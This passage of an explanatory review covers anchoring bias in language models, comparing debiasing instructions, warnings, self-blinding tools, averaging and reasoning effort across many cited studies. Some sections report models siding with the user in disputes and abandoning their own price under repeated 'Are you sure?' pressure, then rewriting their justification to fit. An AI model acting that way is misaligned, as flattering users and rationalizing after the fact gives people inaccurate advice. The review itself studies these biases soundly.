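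By another measure, the instructions helped, partly narrowing the differences between racial and gender groups. However, both models still favoured Black applicants under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly when it was told to ignore gender or to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender. The two measures can disagree because an instruction can change the answers for all applicants. When told to ignore race and gender, both models were more inclined to say "yes" than when given the blinded scenarios.

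The same could happen with anchors. Suppose a model answers 68 without an anchor, 76 under the high anchor and 60 under the low one. After an instruction to ignore the anchor, it answers 84 and 80 respectively. Its anchoring index has fallen from 1 to 0.25, but its answers are now 14 away from the unanchored answer on average, up from 8. Lou and Sun's shifts and the anchoring index compare only the high and low answers, so neither would show the increase.

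Christian and Mazor also tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates about the dishes, and chose between "you" and "them". Switching which side belonged to the user changed Qwen's preference by 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. Qwen's bias stayed above 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most instructions, but when told not to be sycophantic, it sided against the user by 5.94 logits. A model told to resist an influence isn't told how strong that influence is, so it can't tell how much to correct.

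### Warnings about the bias

A warning describes the influence and leaves the model to decide what to do about it. *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, by Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference on multi-agent systems, tested such warnings. The researchers took 937 yes-or-no questions from a standard test set and made three biased versions of each, for 3,748 prompts including the originals. In each biased version, the user hinted at the wrong answer by saying they thought it was correct, citing a recent news article that gave it, or remarking that everyone else had given it.

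QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, first had to detect the bias and name its type, then write a warning that explained the bias and encouraged critical reflection. The researchers placed the warning straight after the biased prompt and gave the combined text to five other models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 2.5 and two versions of Meta's Llama. All five were more accurate than with the biased prompt alone, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 were more accurate than with no hint.

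That last finding is a reason for caution, because removing a bias should bring a model back to its unbiased accuracy, not above it. The yes-or-no format may be one explanation. A warning to distrust the user's "yes" is a reason to say "no", which was always correct because the hint was always wrong. But when the answer is a number, such as a temperature, being warned to distrust a forecast of 76°F doesn't help a model choose between 60 and 90. The researchers also added warnings only to biased prompts, so the gain may come partly from the encouragement to think harder, which might have helped on the ordinary questions too. Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt can have disproportionate effects in a yes-or-no format.

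Warnings also depend on detecting the hint, which QwQ did unevenly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 1.00 for the hint about everyone else and 0.91 for the news article, but only 0.12 for the user's own opinion, and it often mistook prompts containing that opinion for unbiased ones. The user's opinion also harmed accuracy most when it was in the original prompt, and was the hardest hint to counteract with a warning. People often introduce numerical anchors this way, as in "I was thinking around $80, but what would you charge?"

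Huang and colleagues' Anti-DP prompt, the closest thing to a warning about a numerical anchor, lowered the anchored share only on two-step questions.

### Removing the number

The alternative is to keep the number out of the prompt that the answering model reads. Sometimes a person can leave it out. In the grading experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the earlier score was a line in the prompt, and a company that runs such a grader could delete it. If the prompt comes from a user, a model can edit the number out first. Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues introduced this method as "selfhelp" in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), alongside a set of 13,465 prompts for testing several kinds of bias. Selfhelp spares people from writing examples of each bias by hand, and it is the single rewrite that worked well for GPT-4o in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

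Rewriting works less well if the original stays in the conversation. Christian and Mazor showed models a full scenario, then a version with race and gender removed, presented as the model's own rewrite. They then told the model to forget the original and answer only the rewritten scenario. Group differences were no longer detectable, but the answers were farther from the blinded answers than when the model received no help: 3.81 logits versus 1.34 for Qwen, and 7.25 versus 3.85 for GPT-4.1. The rewritten text has to replace the original, which in practice means sending it to the model in a new conversation.

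Christian and Mazor let models blind themselves to information by giving each one a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of itself and reading the reply. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. With no instruction, they almost never used it. Telling a model to ignore something may therefore be more useful for prompting it to blind itself than for changing its answer directly.

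The models did not always blind their copies properly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it sent. Qwen left them in 78%. Numbers can leave traces too. For example, deleting "an expert expects 76°F" but keeping the model's first answer of 75 leaves most of the anchor in the prompt.

To test how the models used the blinded answers, Christian and Mazor supplied correctly edited prompts and the copy's replies. The models mostly accepted the replies, and their answers came closer to the blinded ones than they had with no instruction. In the disputes, though, GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The model that writes the final answer has still seen the information hidden from its copy, so it can reintroduce the bias. Using the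 blinded answer directly prevents this.

### Showing the number after the first answer

Asking the model for its own estimate before showing it the number might combine the benefits of both approaches. Cohen and Hage-Youssef, in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, tested something close to this in 2026 with two small commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model recommended a price for a T-shirt from a brief listing costs, target margins and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, their average recommendations were $63.71 and $56.97, respectively.

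One design added a sentence after the brief saying that somebody, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a particular price. Claude's average recommendation was $11.79 higher when the suggestion was $78 than when it was $52, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.45. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the suggestions were $70 and $47, and the index was about 0.69. Both indices use averages, not medians. Neither model was told to ignore the suggestion, but both gave little weight to absurd ones. A suggested price of $1,000 raised Claude's average by 48 cents and GPT-5.4 Mini's by $5.55.

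In the other design, the model gave its own price first. The user then asked whether the model was sure and passed on the suggestion, repeating the suggestion up to four more times if the model did not adopt it. The table shows how often Claude recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price | Shown with the brief | After one challenge | After up to five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% |
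| $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 83.4% |
| $1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude's independent answer did not protect it from anchoring. It usually abandoned its own price, and it rewrote its justification to fit the new one. In one conversation, an intern led it to raise its price from $48 to $160, and it justified the change by moving the shirt from the premium to the luxury category. GPT-5.4 Mini yielded to the suggested price less often. After one challenge, 32.1% of its answers matched a suggested price of $70, and 0.8% matched a suggested price of $90.

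The question "Are you sure?" pressures the model as well as showing it the number, so Cohen and Hage-Youssef's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A neutral message with the same price might have shifted Claude's estimate less. Even so, anyone who wants an independent estimate from a model should record the first answer and not ask the model to revise it.

### What removal costs

Removing an irrelevant number has no downside except the effort of finding it, but removing an informative one can make the answer worse. It would do so on the Ottawa question, where the forecast of 76°F was closer to the truth than the unanchored answer of 68°F.

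The effect of removing the anchor depends on what the model already knows. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a median anchoring index of 0.000 on general-knowledge questions because it gave the answer it knew regardless of the anchor, so removal would have changed nothing. On questions about invented quantities, the anchor was the only information in the prompt, and using it as the estimate was arguably rational, according to the paper. Without it, the model could only guess. Removal is therefore most useful when a model knows enough to make a reasonable estimate but not enough to resist a bad number. The paper did not test questions of that kind.

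Some tasks require the number. A model can't judge whether $80 is a fair price without reading it. The model can still estimate a price in a separate conversation that doesn't mention $80, and the user can compare that estimate with the $80.

A similar method still uses the information in a useful forecast. The model answers without seeing the forecast, and the user or a simple program then combines the two numbers with a fixed weight. With a blinded answer of 68°F, a forecast of 76°F and three-quarters of the weight on the forecast, the result is 74°F. The anchoring index describes the same kind of weighted average, but here the user sets the weight based on the forecaster's record. Without a record, the user has to judge how far to trust the forecaster.

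## Do opposing anchors cancel out when they are combined or averaged?

Opposing anchors cancel out when they pull an answer equally far up and down, which usually requires them to be about the same distance above and below the answer the model would have given without them. When Lou and Sun showed GPT-4 a high and a low prediction together, its answer returned to the unanchored baseline on eight of 12 questions and stayed 35% to 93% above it on the other four. Asking a model for several estimates in one reply, which also gives numbers to average, had no consistent effect on the anchoring index.

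### Arguing against the anchor

The idea of countering an anchor with something that points the other way comes from research on people. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) starts from the theory that an anchor brings to mind information consistent with it. Someone who considers whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks thinks of Mercedes and BMWs, and then relies too heavily on expensive cars when estimating the average price. Thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong should correct this bias.

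To test this, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked each what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and others about 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend thought the price was too low (if he had said 2,800) or too high (if he had said 5,000), and asked them what argued against his price.

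| Condition | Average estimate after 5,000 | Average estimate after 2,800 | Shift | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No counter-arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counter-arguments | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 | 0.16 |

The shift was two-thirds smaller when experts gave counter-arguments. The remaining shift could be chance (one-sided p just under 0.08), but each average comes from only 15 people, and Mussweiler and colleagues conclude that the method did not remove the bias completely. The friend's opinion may explain part of the drop, because it indicated which way the experts should adjust their estimates. The arguments probably mattered too, since experts who heard the high price and gave more arguments against it tended to give lower estimates.

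A second experiment varied the anchors and the arguments independently. Thirty-one students estimated the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that opposition leader Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate. The researchers told them that a random process had picked the anchor, which was 20% or 80%. Before estimating, some students listed three arguments for the event, some listed three against it, and some listed none. The table gives the average estimates in standard deviations above or below the mean for each question.

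| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| For the event | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Against the event | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

Arguments for the event raised the estimates after both anchors, and arguments against it lowered them. Neither set of arguments changed the shift significantly. Pairing each anchor with the arguments that oppose it gives −0.26 after the 80% anchor and 0.12 after the 20% anchor, so the shift reverses, from 0.76 to −0.38. With about ten students in each group, the exact figure is unreliable. But the pattern suggests that an anchor and a set of arguments are separate influences, which cancel out only if they are equally strong. Mussweiler and colleagues also warn that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment.

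The online essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* recommends a numerical version of the same idea. After seeing a number that is too high, the reader should think of one that is clearly too low and dwell on it briefly. The essay cites no test of this suggestion.

### Two guesses from one person

Gaertig and Simmons (*The Psychology of Second Guesses*, 2021) explain that averaging guesses from many people works because their individual biases and random errors cancel out. Averaging two guesses from the same person also helps, but less.

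Scientific American's *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?* describes the best-known test. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people trivia questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again. The second guesses were worse than the first, but the average of the two was better than the first alone. Averaging reduced the error by 2.5% to 10.4% (a 95% interval) when the second guess came immediately, and by 11.6% to 20.4% when it came three weeks later, presumably because people had forgotten their first guess and relied on it less.

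Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to get a more independent second guess without making people wait. They told people to "assume that your first estimate is off the mark", think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. According to Boing Boing (2009), averaging the two guesses gave roughly half the gain of averaging with a second person's guess, while simply guessing again did little.

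Averaging helps only with the right instructions, though. Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing* describes experiments in which people considered whether their initial guess was too high or too low before guessing again. Their second guesses tended to be more extreme than the first, and averaging the two guesses reduced accuracy.

All of these methods depend on the two guesses having different errors. If an anchor shifts both guesses in the same way, averaging them does not remove the shift.

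### The arithmetic

There are three ways to apply these ideas to a language model. A prompt can show both anchors at once. A user can ask the question in two separate conversations, one with each anchor, and average the answers. Or a prompt with a single anchor can ask for several estimates, which a program then averages.

In the mixing picture used to explain the anchoring index, where *w* is the weight on the anchor and *e* is the model's own estimate, the average of two separate runs, one with a high anchor *H* and one with a low anchor *L*, is:

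> average answer = (1 − *w*)*e* + *wM*, where *M* = (*H* + *L*) ÷ 2

The average is therefore the unanchored estimate *e* pulled towards the anchors' midpoint *M* with the same weight *w* as before, so it differs from *e* by *w*(*M* − *e*). In the Ottawa example, the anchors are 60°F and 76°F. Their midpoint is 68°F, which is also the model's answer without a prediction, so the pulls cancel whatever the weight. If the predictions were 76°F and 90°F, the midpoint would be 83°F, and a model with a weight of 0.8 would average 80°F. The 76°F prediction alone would have given 74.4°F, which is closer to the unanchored 68°F.

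Anchors evenly spaced around the unanchored answer cancel out when averaged only if they have the same weight. If the unanchored answer is 68°F, a 76°F anchor with a weight of 0.9 gives 75.2°F and a 60°F anchor with a weight of 0.5 gives 64°F. The average is 69.6°F, which is 1.6°F above the unanchored answer. Some experiments find that high anchors pull more strongly, which would push averages upwards.

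Averaging more runs with the same anchor removes only random variation. GPT-4's answer of 75.73°F after the 76°F prediction is already an average of 30 runs. If different models all read the same anchor, averaging their answers also averages the anchor's effects on them, so the remaining effect is weaker than in the most susceptible model but not zero.

Averaging over several anchors doesn't cancel their effect if they all lie on the same side of the model's unanchored answer. In the grading experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave an average grade of 4.245 without a prior score, and all four prior scores were below that. Their mean was 2.475, and each extra point in the prior score added 0.267 to the grade. Multiplying this weight by the gap between the two means predicts a drop of 0.267 × 1.77, or 0.47, in the average grade, and the actual drop was 0.43. With step-by-step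 analysis, the same method predicts a drop of 1.00, but the actual drop was 0.63, so a constant weight is only an approximation.

### Both predictions in one prompt

Lou and Sun based their two-anchor prompt on the popular advice that people making decisions should gather information from as many angles as possible. For each of the 12 questions with expert predictions, they gave GPT-4 both predictions and recorded its average answer. They did not test GPT-4o this way.

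The table compares these answers with GPT-4's answers when it saw only one prediction. The single-prediction answers come from runs with chain-of-thought prompting, the only runs for which Lou and Sun report answers instead of differences. The "average" column is a new calculation, since Lou and Sun did not average the two single-prediction answers.

| Question | No prediction | Low prediction only | High prediction only | Average of the two runs | Both in one prompt |
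| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10.00 | 8.73 | 13.52 | 11.13 | 10.07 |
| 6 | 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 452,063 | 453,543 |
| 7 | 78.00 | 74.70 | 81.93 | 78.32 | 78.00 |
| 8 (Ottawa) | 68.00 | 60.90 | 75.73 | 68.32 | 68.53 |
| 9 | 4,206,205 | 5,307,623 | 6,230,228 | 5,768,926 | 5,692,238 |
| 10 | 100.76 | 100.10 | 102.36 | 101.23 | 100.93 |
| 11 | 16.00 | 19.50 | 22.76 | 21.13 | 22.00 |
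| 12 | 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,216 | 3,078 |
| 13 | 59.06 | 58.11 | 60.25 | 59.18 | 58.74 |
| 14 | 166.61 | 164.23 | 169.59 | 166.91 | 166.58 |
| 15 | 62.38 | 62.14 | 62.64 | 62.39 | 62.38 |
| 16 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 11.70 | 10.35 | 10.00 |

On eight questions, one prediction is above the baseline and the other is below it, and the answer to the prompt with both predictions is within 1% of the baseline. On questions 6, 9, 11 and 16, both predictions pull the answer up, and it stays well above the baseline when they are shown together. On question 6, GPT-4 answered 453,543 with both predictions and 234,700 with neither. The formula predicts this kind of shift when the midpoint is far from the baseline.

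Putting both anchors in one prompt gave results within 5% of the average of two separate runs on every question except question 5. On the eight questions where the anchors were on either side of the baseline, the two-anchor prompt came closer to the baseline than the average did six times. This may be because the model saw both predictions together, or because the separate runs used chain-of-thought prompting.

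A two-anchor prompt yields one answer per question, so the anchoring shift, the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor answers, cannot be measured. To test whether the anchors still affect the answer, an experiment would have to change the pair, for example by showing 60°F and 76°F in one version and 70°F and 86°F in another, and check whether the answer moves with it. Questions 6, 9, 11 and 16 come closest to such a test because their pairs lie off to one side, and on those questions the answer did follow the pair.

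Moving away from the baseline isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who reads two experts' forecasts, both above last week's figure, has good reason to raise their own. The move is a mistake only if the baseline was the better answer, and Lou and Sun do not compare the answers with the actual outcomes.

For Ottawa, the outcome was 84°F. The two-anchor answer of 68.53°F missed by about 15.5 degrees, while the answer after the high prediction alone missed by only 8.3. Averaging the answers from the separate runs would not have helped, because both were too low. They missed by 8.27 and 23.10 degrees, so their average would have missed by 15.69, the mean of the two errors. Averaging two answers gives a smaller error than the mean of their errors only when the answers fall on opposite sides of the outcome.

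### The first hint as a hidden anchor

The baseline in these experiments may be anchored too, because its prompt still contains the first hint. For Ottawa, the hint and the baseline answer are both 68°F.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* does not include the other first hints for these 12 questions, but GPT-4's answers suggest that it often repeated them. On ten of the questions, it gave the same answer in all 30 runs, despite the temperature of 0.8. One of these answers was 4,206,205. A model estimating a quantity in the millions would probably round it and would be unlikely to give the same seven digits 30 times, so copying from the prompt is the most likely explanation.

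Lou and Sun considered whether the models were blindly copying the first hint. They found that the answers varied widely on the eight questions where that hint is irrelevant. This shows that the models can tell a usable hint from a useless one, but they may still just copy a usable one.

If the baseline is a copy of the first hint, the eight successes are harder to interpret. The two-anchor prompt probably included that hint, since the prompts with one prediction did. If so, GPT-4 saw three numbers, with the hint between the two predictions. It may have returned to 68 by choosing the hint, averaging the predictions, or ignoring them. All three give about the same answer, so we can't tell from the results which it did.

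The single-anchor prompts also combine two numbers. In one of Lou and Sun's examples, GPT-4 had to predict the price of the last device announced at Apple's 2018 developer conference. The first hint was the price of an iPhone 8, $699, and the second was the price of an Apple Watch, $399. GPT-4 answered $499, between the two. An experiment on opposing anchors would need a baseline without any hint, even if the model's answers then varied more.

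### Choosing the second anchor

Averaging looks better in tests than it would in practice, because researchers usually place the anchors around the true value. On the avocado question in SynAnchors, a model that knew nothing about avocados and repeated whichever anchor it saw would average 7.25 billion cubic metres, about 5% above the true 6.9 billion.

If a model copied both of Jhang's anchors, 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, the average of its two answers would be 8.3% too high. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) would equal the true value.

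To offset a real anchor, the user has to invent an opposing one. Suppose a seller asks $80 for something the model would value at $60 if it hadn't seen the price. The opposing anchor should be $40, but calculating that requires knowing the $60 estimate, which the user could then use directly. An invented anchor is therefore useful only if the user can roughly guess the unanchored estimate but can't obtain it.

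When two opposing numbers already exist, such as a buyer's offer and a seller's price, showing the model both is better than showing it one, but its answer still depends on their midpoint. If the seller asks for more, the midpoint rises, and the model's answer will probably rise too.

### Several estimates in one reply

Jhang tested whether asking a model for several estimates makes it less susceptible to a single anchor. Experiment A has 50 questions about factual quantities, each in five versions. One version has no anchor, and the other four pair a high or low number with a random or "reliable" source. Each version comes in two formats. In the direct format, the model gives one number. In the multi-estimate format, it gives five estimates, each with a weight for its likelihood, and a program computes the weighted average.

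In another of Jhang's experiments, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, and its direct answer was 2%.

With random anchors, Qwen3-8B's average anchoring index fell from 0.946 in the direct format to 0.338 with five estimates, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.039 to 0.197. The table shows the change for all six configurations, which include Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings. A negative number means less anchoring with five estimates.

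| Configuration | Change in index | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.608 | −1.955 to 0.723 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.158 | −0.777 to 1.133 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.005 | −0.151 to 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.057 | −0.187 to 0.049 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | +0.038 | −0.036 to 0.145 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | −0.048 | −0.103 to −0.003 |

The two largest changes are the least certain. The interval for Qwen3-8B ranges from a huge reduction to a substantial increase, and its direct index of 0.946 has an interval from −0.231 to 2.231. When the same numbers came from the "reliable" source, its direct index was about −0.37, meaning that its answers were on average higher after the low number. This pattern is more plausibly due to chance than to the model following random numbers but moving away from reliable ones.

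The design makes such swings likely. Each answer in the main comparison comes from a single call to the model, and the two anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25. If a model gives an answer ten times larger under the high anchor than under the low one, perhaps because it confused units, that question has an index of 2.8. The index counts the whole difference as the anchor's effect, but one call per condition isn't enough to separate that effect from random error.

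Jhang therefore calls these figures descriptive. Before collecting the main data, Jhang chose which comparisons would count as formal tests. Qwen3-8B had none because it served only as a benchmark, and simulations suggested that the format comparison for gpt-oss-120b would have too little statistical power. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were excluded because they could already recall too many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only configuration with a formal test of whether five estimates change the effect of a random anchor, and the test found no significant change. Its direct index was only 0.019, so there was almost no anchoring to reduce.

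### Why five estimates are not five opinions

A model writes its five estimates in one reply, and each depends on the text before it, including the anchor and the earlier estimates. If the first estimate is close to the anchor, the rest are likely to cluster around it. This is more like the immediate second guess in Vul and Pashler's study than the one made three weeks later, and the first estimate remains in the text while the model writes the others.

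Statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of *n* estimates has a random error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is:

> σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

Averaging five independent estimates (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a fifth, but with a correlation of 0.9 it cuts the variance by only 8%. The formula covers only random error, and averaging does not reduce a pull towards the anchor that all five estimates share.

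Jhang also found that Qwen3-8B's five estimates in the anchoring experiment typically spread about 10% around their average. The anchors were 50% above the true value or a third below it, so a group of estimates that starts near an anchor will rarely reach the true value, let alone pass it. Jhang planned this exploratory analysis after seeing the results. If the fall in Qwen3-8B's index is real, it may have come from averaging out a few wild answers rather than from weaker anchoring.

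### What extra estimates cost

Asking for several estimates can make answers worse even when there is no anchor. Jhang gave four models probability problems, such as working out the chance that someone has a condition after a positive test, in which the prompt contains all the information needed for an exact answer. Average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Format | Average error |
| --- | --- |
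| One direct answer | 5.05 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic, then one answer | 0.76 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 |

Asking the model for several weighted estimates doubled the error compared with asking for a single answer. The request itself, not the averaging formula, made the estimates worse, since ignoring the weights in the same replies changed the error by only 0.05 points. However, the answer could be calculated exactly, so a range of guesses had little to add, and the result may not hold for quantities that the model can only estimate.

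A small pilot by Jhang found less anchoring with five estimates on an unusual scale. GPT-4o-mini combined the rates of two groups after seeing an irrelevant high or low number. Its answers shifted by 3.27 percentage points on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 0.87 points when it answered on a scale of 0 to 13 and a program converted the result. A model can't easily copy "80%" onto a scale that ends at 13. But the pilot had only four problems per condition. In a larger preregistered test without irrelevant anchors, scales ending at 13 or 15 increased the average error on probability problems by 6.8 to 11.5 points. Such scales may also make the correct answer harder to express.

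## Do reasoning models anchor less, and does other training help?

In the broadest comparison so far, reasoning models anchored less than small models but barely less than GPT-4o, a large model without reasoning training. Kraishan compared models with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring. Other changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it or editing its internal activity, have produced gains that are small or hard to attribute to reduced anchoring.

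### What reasoning training changes

Reasoning training changes the model itself, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt changes only the text the model reads. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning on many problems and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model learns to reason at length without being asked, and often tries several approaches before it settles on one. Users can usually control how much it writes through a token limit or an effort setting such as "low" or "high".

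Reasoning training could plausibly reduce anchoring, since a model that checks its own estimate has more chances to discard an irrelevant number. But the training problems are mostly ones a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. Most numbers in a mathematics problem matter to the answer, so the training probably gives a model little practice at ignoring irrelevant ones.

### Eleven models, two of them trained to reason

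Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on SynAnchors, including two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in thinking mode. The table compares these two with the rest when no technique was used to reduce anchoring.

| Model | Two-step: average index | Two-step: anchored | One-step: anchored | All questions: anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
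| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.463 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Five other small models | 0.389 to 0.618 | 38.5% to 63.0% | 34.2% to 67.5% | 42.4% to 60.5% |

The two reasoning models have the lowest totals, but they were anchored on only a few fewer questions than GPT-4o. Qwen3 was anchored on 22 of 100 questions, DeepSeek-R1 on 25 of 100 and GPT-4o on 27 of 99. If each total came from a separate random sample of questions, the gap between Qwen3 and GPT-4o would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. All three models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be more precise, but a five-point gap is still weak evidence.

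On the one-step questions, where the number is irrelevant and anchoring is most clearly a mistake, Qwen3 did better than GPT-4o but DeepSeek-R1, the other reasoning model, did not. DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on six of 40 questions and GPT-4o on five of 39, and their average R-Errors were nearly equal, at 0.112 and 0.114. Qwen3 was anchored on two questions and had an R-Error of 0.080.

The gap between the reasoning models and the weakest small models is much larger, but it is partly an artefact. The smallest models often failed to give a usable number, so some of their questions did not count. Qwen2.5-0.5B has the highest total, 60.5%, but its percentages are consistent only if just two of the 60 two-step questions counted, so its total comes almost entirely from one-step questions.

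### Why the panel can't isolate reasoning

The reasoning models differ from most of the others in size as well as training. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, while the open models without reasoning training have between 0.5 and 8 billion. A larger model has usually learned more facts, so it is more likely to have a decent estimate of the number of trees in the Amazon before it sees the anchor. Scale and knowledge alone might account for much of the difference in scores. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, scored 27.3%, against 34.7% for the best of the small models, which leaves only two to five points for reasoning to explain.

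The models also differed in how much they could write. The reasoning models could work through the question in writing before giving a visible answer, despite the standing instruction to be concise, while the other nine had to reply almost immediately. Even if the reasoning models clearly anchored less, it would therefore be unclear whether their training mattered or only the extra text.

DeepSeek-R1 may have had a further advantage because it wrote the candidate questions for SynAnchors, and a model may well have some information about the topics of the questions it proposes, such as avocado irrigation.

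Two more runs would have helped isolate the effect of reasoning. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B only with thinking on, and running it with thinking off would have kept the model's size and stored knowledge the same. They could also have compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative without the reasoning training.

According to Jhang, Yoshiki Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models were less anchored in simulated price negotiations.

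### The same model with reasoning on and off

Kraishan's experiment on business scenarios, described earlier, was designed to compare models' answers with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can answer with reasoning switched off, so each was tested both ways. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan paired them with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. The paired models also differ in other ways, so differences in their anchoring may not come from reasoning alone.

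Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens each model used. The averages per call were:

| Token limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Only Claude's reasoning grew much longer as the token limit rose, and it stayed far below the higher limits. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. The limits did not constrain DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3, which exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. Reporting only the limits would have suggested that the experiment tested four amounts of reasoning in each model, when in most of them it tested one or two.

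Kraishan therefore checked whether anchoring fell as the number of tokens actually used went up, and found that it did not fall reliably. All seven models anchored, with scores from about 0.11 of the answer scale in Qwen3's thinking version to 0.20 in Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. Those two models come from different companies, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with reasoning.

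The main comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models pools six biases, including framing and loss aversion, and only five of its 30 scenarios concern anchoring. Across all 30, the reasoning models' answers shifted slightly more than those of their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). This pooled result is weak evidence about anchoring specifically, and a test on the five anchoring scenarios alone could miss a modest improvement.

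So the experiment shows that reasoning doesn't eliminate anchoring, at least with up to about 3,400 tokens per call, but it can't rule out a reduction of, say, a fifth. It also didn't test the much longer reasoning that some models produce at their highest settings.

### Low effort and high effort

Jhang's experiment with random and "reliable" numbers also compared one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low and high effort on the same 50 questions. The other configurations were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b at medium effort, and Qwen3-8B with thinking off. The table gives the average index for single direct answers, on Jhang's logarithmic scale, and the share of answers each model already knew in a preliminary check.

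| Configuration | Already known | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | 80% | −0.030 | 0.429 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 70% | 0.019 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 85% | 0.042 | 0.221 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 80% | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 40% | 0.039 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 15% | 0.946 | −0.371 |

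For random numbers, reasoning effort made no visible difference to Gemini's anchoring index, which was 0.042 at low effort and 0.034 at high effort. Both values are so close to zero that more reasoning had almost no anchoring to remove.

When the anchors came from a "reliable reference source", Gemini's answers moved by about 22% of the distance between the two anchors at low effort (95% interval 13% to 32%) and by about 1% at high effort (−21% to 16%). Longer reasoning may have let Gemini work out its own estimate and reject the source's. That would have been the right decision, because the "reliable" numbers were always wrong by a factor of 1.5, although Gemini could not have known this from the prompt. But the difference could also be chance, because the two intervals overlap slightly and Jhang did not plan a test of low against high effort. It could also come from a change in the service,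 because Jhang collected some of the high-effort answers in a later period.

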